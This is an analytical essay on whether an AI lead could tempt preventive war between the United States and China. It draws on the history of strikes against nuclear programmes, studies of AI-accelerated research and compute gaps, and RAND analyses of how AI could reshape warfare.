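China was the target of the most serious deliberations about preventing a rival great power from getting the bomb. Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs.

In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance in Asia too little to justify an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked strike, though they were willing to reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting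 for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered a similar attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The United States responded coolly. In October China dispersed its leaders from Beijing because it feared an attack, and it resumed border talks with Moscow.

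The Soviet case was more dangerous than the American one, since China already had nuclear weapons and the border fighting gave Moscow an occasion for war. The American case is closer to a purely preventive decision. Both governments considered Chinese leaders unusually reckless, but both held back, partly because of the damage a war would do and partly because they could not be sure that a strike would destroy everything important. Both then lived with a nuclear-armed China, which suggests that their worst fears had exaggerated the shift in power.

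### China's answer to precision weapons

In 1991 Chinese officers watched American forces destroy much of Iraq's army with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite-aided targeting. Iraq's equipment resembled China's and was in some cases better. In 1993 China's leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under "high-tech" conditions.

Two crises made China's military weakness harder to ignore. China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and in March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China had few means of finding the ships, let alone stopping them. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was a targeting error, but most Chinese officials did not believe it. Beijing sped up its work on missiles, cyber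 operations and anti-satellite weapons.

China bought Russian fighters, submarines and destroyers while it developed weapons of its own. By about 2010 it was deploying a ballistic missile designed to hit moving aircraft carriers. It had found cheaper ways to threaten the ships, bases and satellites that the American way of war depended on, without copying that way of war in full.

The technical lead that the United States demonstrated in the Gulf War accelerated a Chinese military build-up, which eroded that lead in the western Pacific over roughly the next two decades. China did not attack in 1996 or 1999, when it was weak and could expect to be much stronger later. The United States did not attack either, even as its advantage shrank. The shift was gradual, and American leaders had other wars to fight and a profitable trade relationship with China to protect.

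### Do arms races lead to war?

Individual cases can support almost any lesson, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many cases. In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

The contrast between 82% and 4% is implausibly large. Wallace split the world wars into many pairs of enemies, so one war could count as several. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with 86 disputes and different rules for combining wars and measuring military build-ups. In his data, 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14%). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

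Both studies begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that prevented a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying all periods of rivalry between 1816 and 1993. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. But hostile states build weapons because they expect to fight, so even this result may partly reflect that hostility rather than the effect of the arms races. None of the three studies tests whether an unpredictable race is worse than a steady one.

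Nuclear-armed states can have frequent disputes even when deterrence is stable. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compares pairs of these states and finds that moving from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance is associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. One interpretation is that states take more small risks when they trust the nuclear balance to prevent a large war. Two kinds of instability that matter for the China-US rivalry, nuclear danger and frequent crises, can therefore move in opposite directions.

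### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Preventive strikes on a single programme are a narrower test than wars between great powers. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider it when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

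The result for earlier violent conflict has been checked most thoroughly. In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code and data and obtained the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is therefore probably real in this data set, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Re-running the code also does not test whether "seriously considered" was a sound category, since governments hide many such discussions.

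The finding about retaliation also needs caution because its sample covers targets without nuclear weapons, which could not retaliate with them. According to Fuhrmann's own survey, military costs helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation was one reason India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. These considerations can matter in a particular decision even if they do not show up as a general pattern.

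The following list takes the attacks up to 2007 from Fuhrmann.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway | Production set back by months |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Iran's Bushehr power plant | Varying damage |
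| 1991 | United States | Iraqi nuclear sites | Heavy damage, with some sites missed |
| 1993 | United States | Iraqi enrichment plant | Enrichment work curtailed |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi weapons sites | Apparently one nuclear-related plant hit |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria's al-Kibar reactor | Reactor heavily damaged |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Iranian nuclear sites | Enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |
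| 2026 | United States and Israel | Iranian nuclear sites | Uranium still unaccounted for |

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 as peacetime strikes. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, because Iran had never fought Israel or the United States in an open war and had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel and Iran exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024, and the attack on the nuclear sites came a year later. These events fit their theory that earlier fighting makes such an attack more likely better than they fit their forecast.

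The Iranian case also shows that a successful raid may settle little. After twelve days of bombing in June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026, in a conflict that the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) dates to February–April. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) found that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, had made no major change to its assessment in June. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

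Damage has increased, and inspectors now know less than they did before the first attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says monitoring talks cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack.

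The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) argues that a strike may stop a state whose nuclear programme is at an early stage, when rebuilding looks too expensive, but can make a state with an advanced programme more determined and drive its work underground. After the Osiraq raid, Iraq began a much more focused effort to get the bomb and was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

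At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes, according to research from Georgia Tech. Attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons are much rarer. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed, but no major power has bombed another's nuclear programme.

### How AI differs from the bomb

The most obvious difference is that the end of the nuclear monopoly was easy to detect. Within weeks of the Soviet test, an American weather plane collected radioactive material from the air. A powerful AI system can start running in a data centre without leaving any such physical trace, so a government might miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened. Hatz lists AI's digital, hard-to-detect nature among the common objections to the nuclear analogy, along with the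 role of private companies and AI's many civilian uses.

Espionage could also be more valuable in AI than it was in the nuclear race. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A spy who stole an AI model's trained parameters would have the finished product, though running it would still require enough chips. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under very tight security, keeping rivals close behind. Such leaks would shorten a monopoly, but nuclear history provides only a few examples for estimating by how much.

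A more basic disagreement is over how much a lead matters. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless its advantage were immediately decisive, just as it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered enormously in the Second World War and much less in the Cold War. On this reading, the value of the nuclear monopoly depended on whether the country that held it was already fighting for survival.

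The bomb also had a point of sufficiency, because further American warheads added little once the Soviet Union could destroy the largest American cities. AI may have no such point if better systems can keep being put to new uses, or it may reach one early if the most important military tasks turn out to be limited.

If the United States gained a monopoly on advanced AI, China would already have a nuclear arsenal. In that respect, China's position today is much stronger than that of the Soviet Union in 1945, which had no nuclear weapons during the four years of the American nuclear monopoly.

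## Whether an AI lead could be one the rival cannot match

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, but its target was fixed, since a bomb design that worked in 1945 still worked in 1949. An AI lead may be different because the leading system can help build its successor, so the leader could keep advancing while the rival tries to catch up. Whether the rival can eventually match the leader would then depend less on the size of the initial lead than on whether the rival can narrow the gap.

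### How AI speeds up AI research

Developers improve AI models by using more compute and finding better methods. Finding better methods is slow work that involves thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI can now do part of this work, so a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. A company gets this benefit from its best model even without releasing it.

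The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

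METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

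Doubling the rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Suppose half of progress comes from growth in compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the output of new methods grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this reasoning to get a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

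Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, and her answer depends heavily on the equal weights. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired. If she is even roughly right, China, as the follower, could not make up for weaker models by employing more engineers.

### A sharp fall in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

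But the earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Averaged over the whole period, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate and a third of the recent one. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the future than the recent rate.

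Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two broader capability indexes show no comparable break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss data therefore support the view that progress has accelerated, but not that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

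Both sets of findings compare an American company with its own past. If Chinese developers get the same speed-up from their own models a few months later, AI research accelerates in both countries and neither gains a lead the other cannot match.

### How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

Acceleration can widen the gap even if the follower keeps up. In a made-up example, one unit is the progress the leader made in a month before the acceleration, and the follower starts six months behind. The table shows how many units behind the follower would be later.

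| Months from now | Pace never changes | Pace doubles once, lag stays at six months | Pace doubles every year, lag stays at six months | Only the leader's pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| 36 | 6 | 12 | 41 | 42 |

If the pace of AI progress doubles every year, the capability gap after three years is almost seven times as large, though the follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader. Strictly speaking, the follower can still match such a lead. But the leader could do far more with a six-month advantage than it could before, perhaps enough to stop the follower from catching up at all.

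If the leader's pace doubles while the rival's stays the same, the lag grows from six months to nine after one year, fifteen after two and twenty-one after three. In this case, the rival cannot catch up without outside help.

### What helps a follower catch up

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a developer copy abilities without repeating all the work that produced them. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, describes Chinese developers gaining unauthorised access to American models to distil them, partly to get around their shortage of compute. A developer can distil only models it can query, so a company that kept its best systems for its own research would be much harder to copy. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that Mowshowitz describes as a further step beyond GPT-6.2, so comparisons of released models may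 understate the American lead.

Espionage could close that part of the gap, because a thief could take a model the company has not released. However, using the stolen model for research would take many more chips than just running it.

Open-weight models help everyone who is behind the company that releases them. Because the best of these models are Chinese, they currently do more to help other developers catch up with China's best companies than to help China catch up with the United States. They would also make it harder for China to keep a lead if it gained one.

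Published research once spread new methods quickly, but companies now have more reason to keep them secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, although the record does not show how OpenAI achieved it. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it takes this risk more seriously than OpenAI does.

Better methods and cheaper hardware also make an old result cheaper to reproduce. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), cites an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling a developer's compute about every six months. At that rate, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's current model in about seventeen months without adding any chips, if it learned each new method as soon as the leader did. The delay would be shorter if the country also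 added hardware, and longer if the leader kept its methods secret.

### The gap in late 2026

Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay from the same month, puts the lead at three to six months, stretching to nine as Washington tightens access to American technology. Both estimates are commentators' judgements rather than measurements. They are compatible with the test results from earlier in the year, which showed the gap narrowing until June, if the American models of the autumn then widened it again, but they are equally compatible with no change in the gap.

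The gap in compute is clearer and much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The figures Segal reported for May 2025 imply five to one. The three estimates may not count the same things, so they are only weak evidence of a trend, but none suggests that China is catching up.

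Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of their cooling units, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. They put the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

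The shortage extends well beyond one campus. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Together they have the computing power of perhaps 900,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. That ratio overstates the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use its chips.

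Much of China's access to Nvidia chips comes through data centres abroad. Foreign cloud services would give Chinese customers the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. If these figures are right, China can rent about as much compute this year as Huawei had sold in Ascend chips by March. This may help explain why Chinese models have stayed so close to American ones despite China having so little domestic hardware. Washington could also cut off a large part of China's compute, since these rented chips are outside China.

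### Export controls

Huawei's history suggests that the controls have had a large effect. Chris McGuire, a former American official, recounts it in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, and the ones it then made were considerably worse. McGuire argues that Chinese chip factories cannot catch up soon because they lack the world's most complicated manufacturing machines. From Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, he estimates that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia's output.

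McGuire leaned towards an official estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch's later sales figures suggest this was much too low, although some of those chips may contain parts made by TSMC. His main conclusion still holds, because 200 million is more than a hundred times the number of chips Huawei has sold.

American policy has both loosened and tightened. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and CNAS researchers warned that this threatened a key American advantage. They also argue for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which would restrict China's production for years rather than its purchases today. In November 2026, according to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. In December, Pensalwar (2026)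 wrote in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* that more chip controls were coming and urged Congress to go further.

Control over compute becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. Parrack argues that a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time, and so make faster progress. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If three American companies evenly split nine times China's capacity, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project.

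Export controls distort the evidence about the gap. McGuire points out that a rule barring sales of chips much better than China's own gives American chip companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are.

### When a lead becomes lasting economic dominance

Sytsma's report examines when a technical lead would become a *decisive economic advantage*, in which the leader's economic lead reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance. A *decisive strategic advantage*, by contrast, is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. A country could have a decisive economic advantage but lack the political will or the weapons to gain a strategic one.

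In the simplest version of the model, chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in how widely the two economies use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial advantage has faded, they change each year according to

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

If technology leaks to the follower, λₓ is negative and the quality gap tends to close. If the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI and pull further ahead, λₓ is positive and the gap grows by itself. β measures how much the technology improves when it is used more widely, for example because use produces data, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. Sytsma assumes that λ_z is negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too.

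The lead can keep growing even if technology leaks, as long as βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. If each gap would shrink by about 18% a year on its own, both λs are −0.2, and the lead grows when βρ exceeds 0.04, for example when β and ρ are both just above 0.2. A chip shortage limits how fast this loop can run, but it can also create a second loop, in which the leader uses its higher income to buy more chips, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns still more. Wang describes American laboratories whose greater revenue and compute help them attract researchers, including many from China, which fits this second loop.

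Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half of them, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within twenty years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In about a fifth, the leader and follower tended back towards parity. In the rest, the lead was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

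These shares should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. Sytsma drew it at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight simulations assumed that the quality gap feeds itself, and those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold outcomes. The results therefore depend heavily on the sign of λₓ, which the model cannot determine. METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic's research makes a positive value more plausible but doesn't establish it, because METR did not show that AI speeds up Anthropic's research more than everyone else's.

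A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead grew. With fast investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold outcomes from 46% to 62%. This suggests that analysts should worry less about the size of today's lead than about whether having the lead helps the leader extend it.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective response combined strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the quality gap was not self-reinforcing, but in fewer than 12% of cases where it was. In the real rivalry, the United States leads and controls most of the advanced chips, so China would need to find some other supply that American data centres depend on.

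The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task and that companies can deploy it reliably. It leaves out alliances. Relaxing the first assumption would change how and when lasting dominance arrived, but would not rule it out.

### If adoption matters more than the frontier

Some analysts think having the best model is the wrong measure of an AI lead. Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, warns that without more electricity, more factories and wider use of AI, the United States could fall behind China once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of electricity generation, including giant offshore wind turbines, as a way to narrow the gap.

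Sytsma's equations can also be read in China's favour. If AI improved mainly through use in factories and services, and methods kept leaking, the leader could be the country that deployed AI most widely, even if it did not have the best model. China's strength in manufacturing would then matter more than a few months' lead in the laboratory.

The weakness of this argument is that using AI also takes compute. Parrack notes that more chips let a country run more AI workers across its economy, as well as more AI researchers. At Horinger, for example, Huawei can draw on abundant energy but has few chips to use it. Cheap electricity makes up for the poor energy efficiency of chips, but not for a shortage of them. The case for China is strongest if models good enough for most work become cheap to run, and weakest if each improvement at the frontier makes older models much less useful.

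### Signs that a lead is becoming unmatchable

The best single measure would be how long China takes to match each new American model on problems that developers could not have trained their models on. A growing gap in scores would not be enough, because faster progress can widen it while the lag in time stays the same. In the example above, if only the leader's pace doubled, the lag would grow from six months to nine in the first year. Current estimates of the lag range from three months to nine, so this change could go unnoticed. After two years the lag would be fifteen months, which would be hard to overlook.

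It would also help to know whether Chinese companies are getting the same research speed-up. Consistently measured loss curves from DeepSeek or its Chinese competitors would be more informative than another American curve. Independent evidence on how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones would also be more informative, because rivals cannot distil models that have not been released.

The restrictions of November 2026 are a rough test of whether China can match an American lead. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027 with less rented compute and less access to the outputs of American models, China can probably match the lead with its own resources. If they fall steadily behind, they were relying on American technology, and the United States has some control over the size of the gap. It would also be strong evidence against an unmatchable lead if a Chinese company independently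 reproduced an ability that American laboratories had kept to themselves.

Sytsma recommends watching how fast each country deploys AI, how much it invests in hardware and how much deployment improves its models. A lead in all three that grew every year would be more worrying than a spectacular result from one laboratory. He also warns that a country that is behind may be too late to respond if it waits for definitive evidence. But a government that acted on ambiguous signs might respond to a lead that would have disappeared by itself.

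## What AI changes in conventional and cyber war

Even if the United States had an AI lead that China could not close, its armed forces would still have to build the models into weapons, train people to use them and change how they plan. Developers release better models every few months, but armed forces work to much longer timetables. China, for example, aims to complete the basic modernisation of its military by 2035, according to *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026).

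Armed forces may also start using a model before anyone knows how far to trust it. In March, Defense One (2026) reported that an AI company official was most worried that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic learned only afterwards that American planners had used its tools for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them, though planners were still using them in the Middle East. The country with the best models can therefore lose access to some of them through disputes with the companies that make them.

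Proposals to speed up AI adoption mostly concern institutions. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend more computing power, hardened networks and officers who understand AI. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wants the Pentagon to accept more operational risk and drop failed projects quickly, but would modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) add that the Pentagon needs a more agile culture.

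### Quantity against quality

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) is the most systematic study of what AI would change in war. It divides war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

In the first of these, the RAND researchers expect AI to favour quantity. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the report, describes a battle between 300 superb autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, yet the drones win. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. A force's strength is then the quality of each unit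 multiplied by the square of the number of units:

- Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones destroy every fighter and have about 300 aircraft left (the square root of the difference). Because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, a threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality. The RAND researchers based the figure of nine on Germany's Me 262 jet, which had roughly that edge over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. They think a ninefold advantage is about the most any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

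Adding aircraft used to be the expensive option because each one needed a trained pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 300 fighters each cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as the fighters they defeat.

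This result assumes that many drones can attack the same fighter at once. If the battle broke up into separate duels, each side's strength would grow only in proportion to its numbers. The side using drones would then need more than 2,700 of them, at almost twice the cost of the fighters. Distance and jamming could make it hard to bring so many drones together over the western Pacific.

American forces have the most to change because they have long favoured quality over quantity. In a 1979 study cited in CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the unit cost of new fighters had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. Layton (2026), in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, warns that factories build crewed aircraft too slowly to replace losses before a great-power war is decided. McNally (2025), in *The Affordable Mass the Air Force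 Is Looking For*, argues that the US Air Force cannot overcome the range and numbers of China's air force by buying crewed aircraft alone.

The United States might not win a competition over who can field more weapons. China leads in manufacturing, so AI that made numbers more important could help China even if American models were better.

### Who could build the autonomous weapons?

Chang (2021) reached the opposite conclusion by looking at chips instead of airframes. In the third essay of an MIT doctoral dissertation on AI and the China-US balance, Chang used supply-chain data to assess how well each country could equip its forces with AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The United States and its allies control the production of advanced AI chips. Chang concluded that, if such weapons proved decisive, this control would almost certainly let the United States make better use of them for at least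 ten years, until 2031 or later. China could divert civilian chips or use older ones, but Chang expected both to fail for technical reasons.

Five years later, China is still far behind in chips, as Chang predicted. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million AI chips by March 2026. If one of these chips could run a large robotic aircraft, 5,000 aircraft would use about a third of 1% of them. For a force of that size, China's chip shortage would probably limit the training of military AI more than the number of aircraft it could equip. Chang's conclusion is stronger for weapons that need the most advanced chips, or that China would have to build by the million.

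### Hiding against finding

*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were gaining the advantage over technologies of detection. The RAND researchers likewise expect AI to help the side that hides. Both views run against American planners' decades-old hope that computers would show them everything on the battlefield.

Some researchers call AI systems that plan deception "fog of war machines". Such a system could move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic and direct swarms of decoys. It could also deliberately reveal some real units to make the enemy doubt the rest of what it sees.

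Part of their argument is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. For example, if ten of a hundred similar objects are real launchers and the rest are decoys, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them. This figure overstates the difficulty, since an attacker may need only a good guess, or enough missiles to hit all hundred. A stronger point is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

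Better hiding would help American ships and scattered air units survive China's long-range missiles, and Chinese mobile launchers survive American strikes. It would most hurt the side that has to find and destroy its opponent quickly. The same problem arises with nuclear missiles and submarines, where the stakes are much higher.

### Who makes the decisions?

The RAND researchers expect *mission command*, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units choose how to achieve them, to work better than either a single brilliant commander at headquarters or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not. AI helps both use what they know, but it cannot pass information between them when an enemy is jamming their communications.

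American doctrine already favours mission command, while China's armed forces have traditionally been more centralised, partly because the Communist Party wants to keep control of them. This should give the United States an advantage, as long as its commanders don't use better data to manage every unit themselves. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that AI changes how people and machines share the thinking, as well as speeding up existing decisions. An army could therefore buy an excellent system and make worse decisions, for example if the system hid uncertainty that a human staff would have pointed out.

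### Why a perfect intelligence could still lose

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that a war between great powers would be hard to win even if one side had AGI. The argument starts from the fact that armies avoid being predictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two routes and the defender can block only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent defender will block the wrong route half the time.

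Weisiger points out that Germany took a tremendous risk in its 1940 defeat of France, which is often cited as a triumph of strategy. The French and British could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might identify the best available gamble, but the plan could still fail. AGI might also have blind spots, as current AI does, and an enemy would look for them.

Greater speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would have to keep replacing lost equipment, and its factories' output would limit what the AGI could achieve. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a great power's core interests. Even a battlefield victory might not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

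Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than many people expect. If leaders agreed, they would have little reason to start a preventive war over it. In the bargaining model, Weisiger's conclusion means that Δ, the expected fall in the weaker side's chance of winning, is small. But governments act on their own estimates of Δ, and Weisiger accepts that AI could be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

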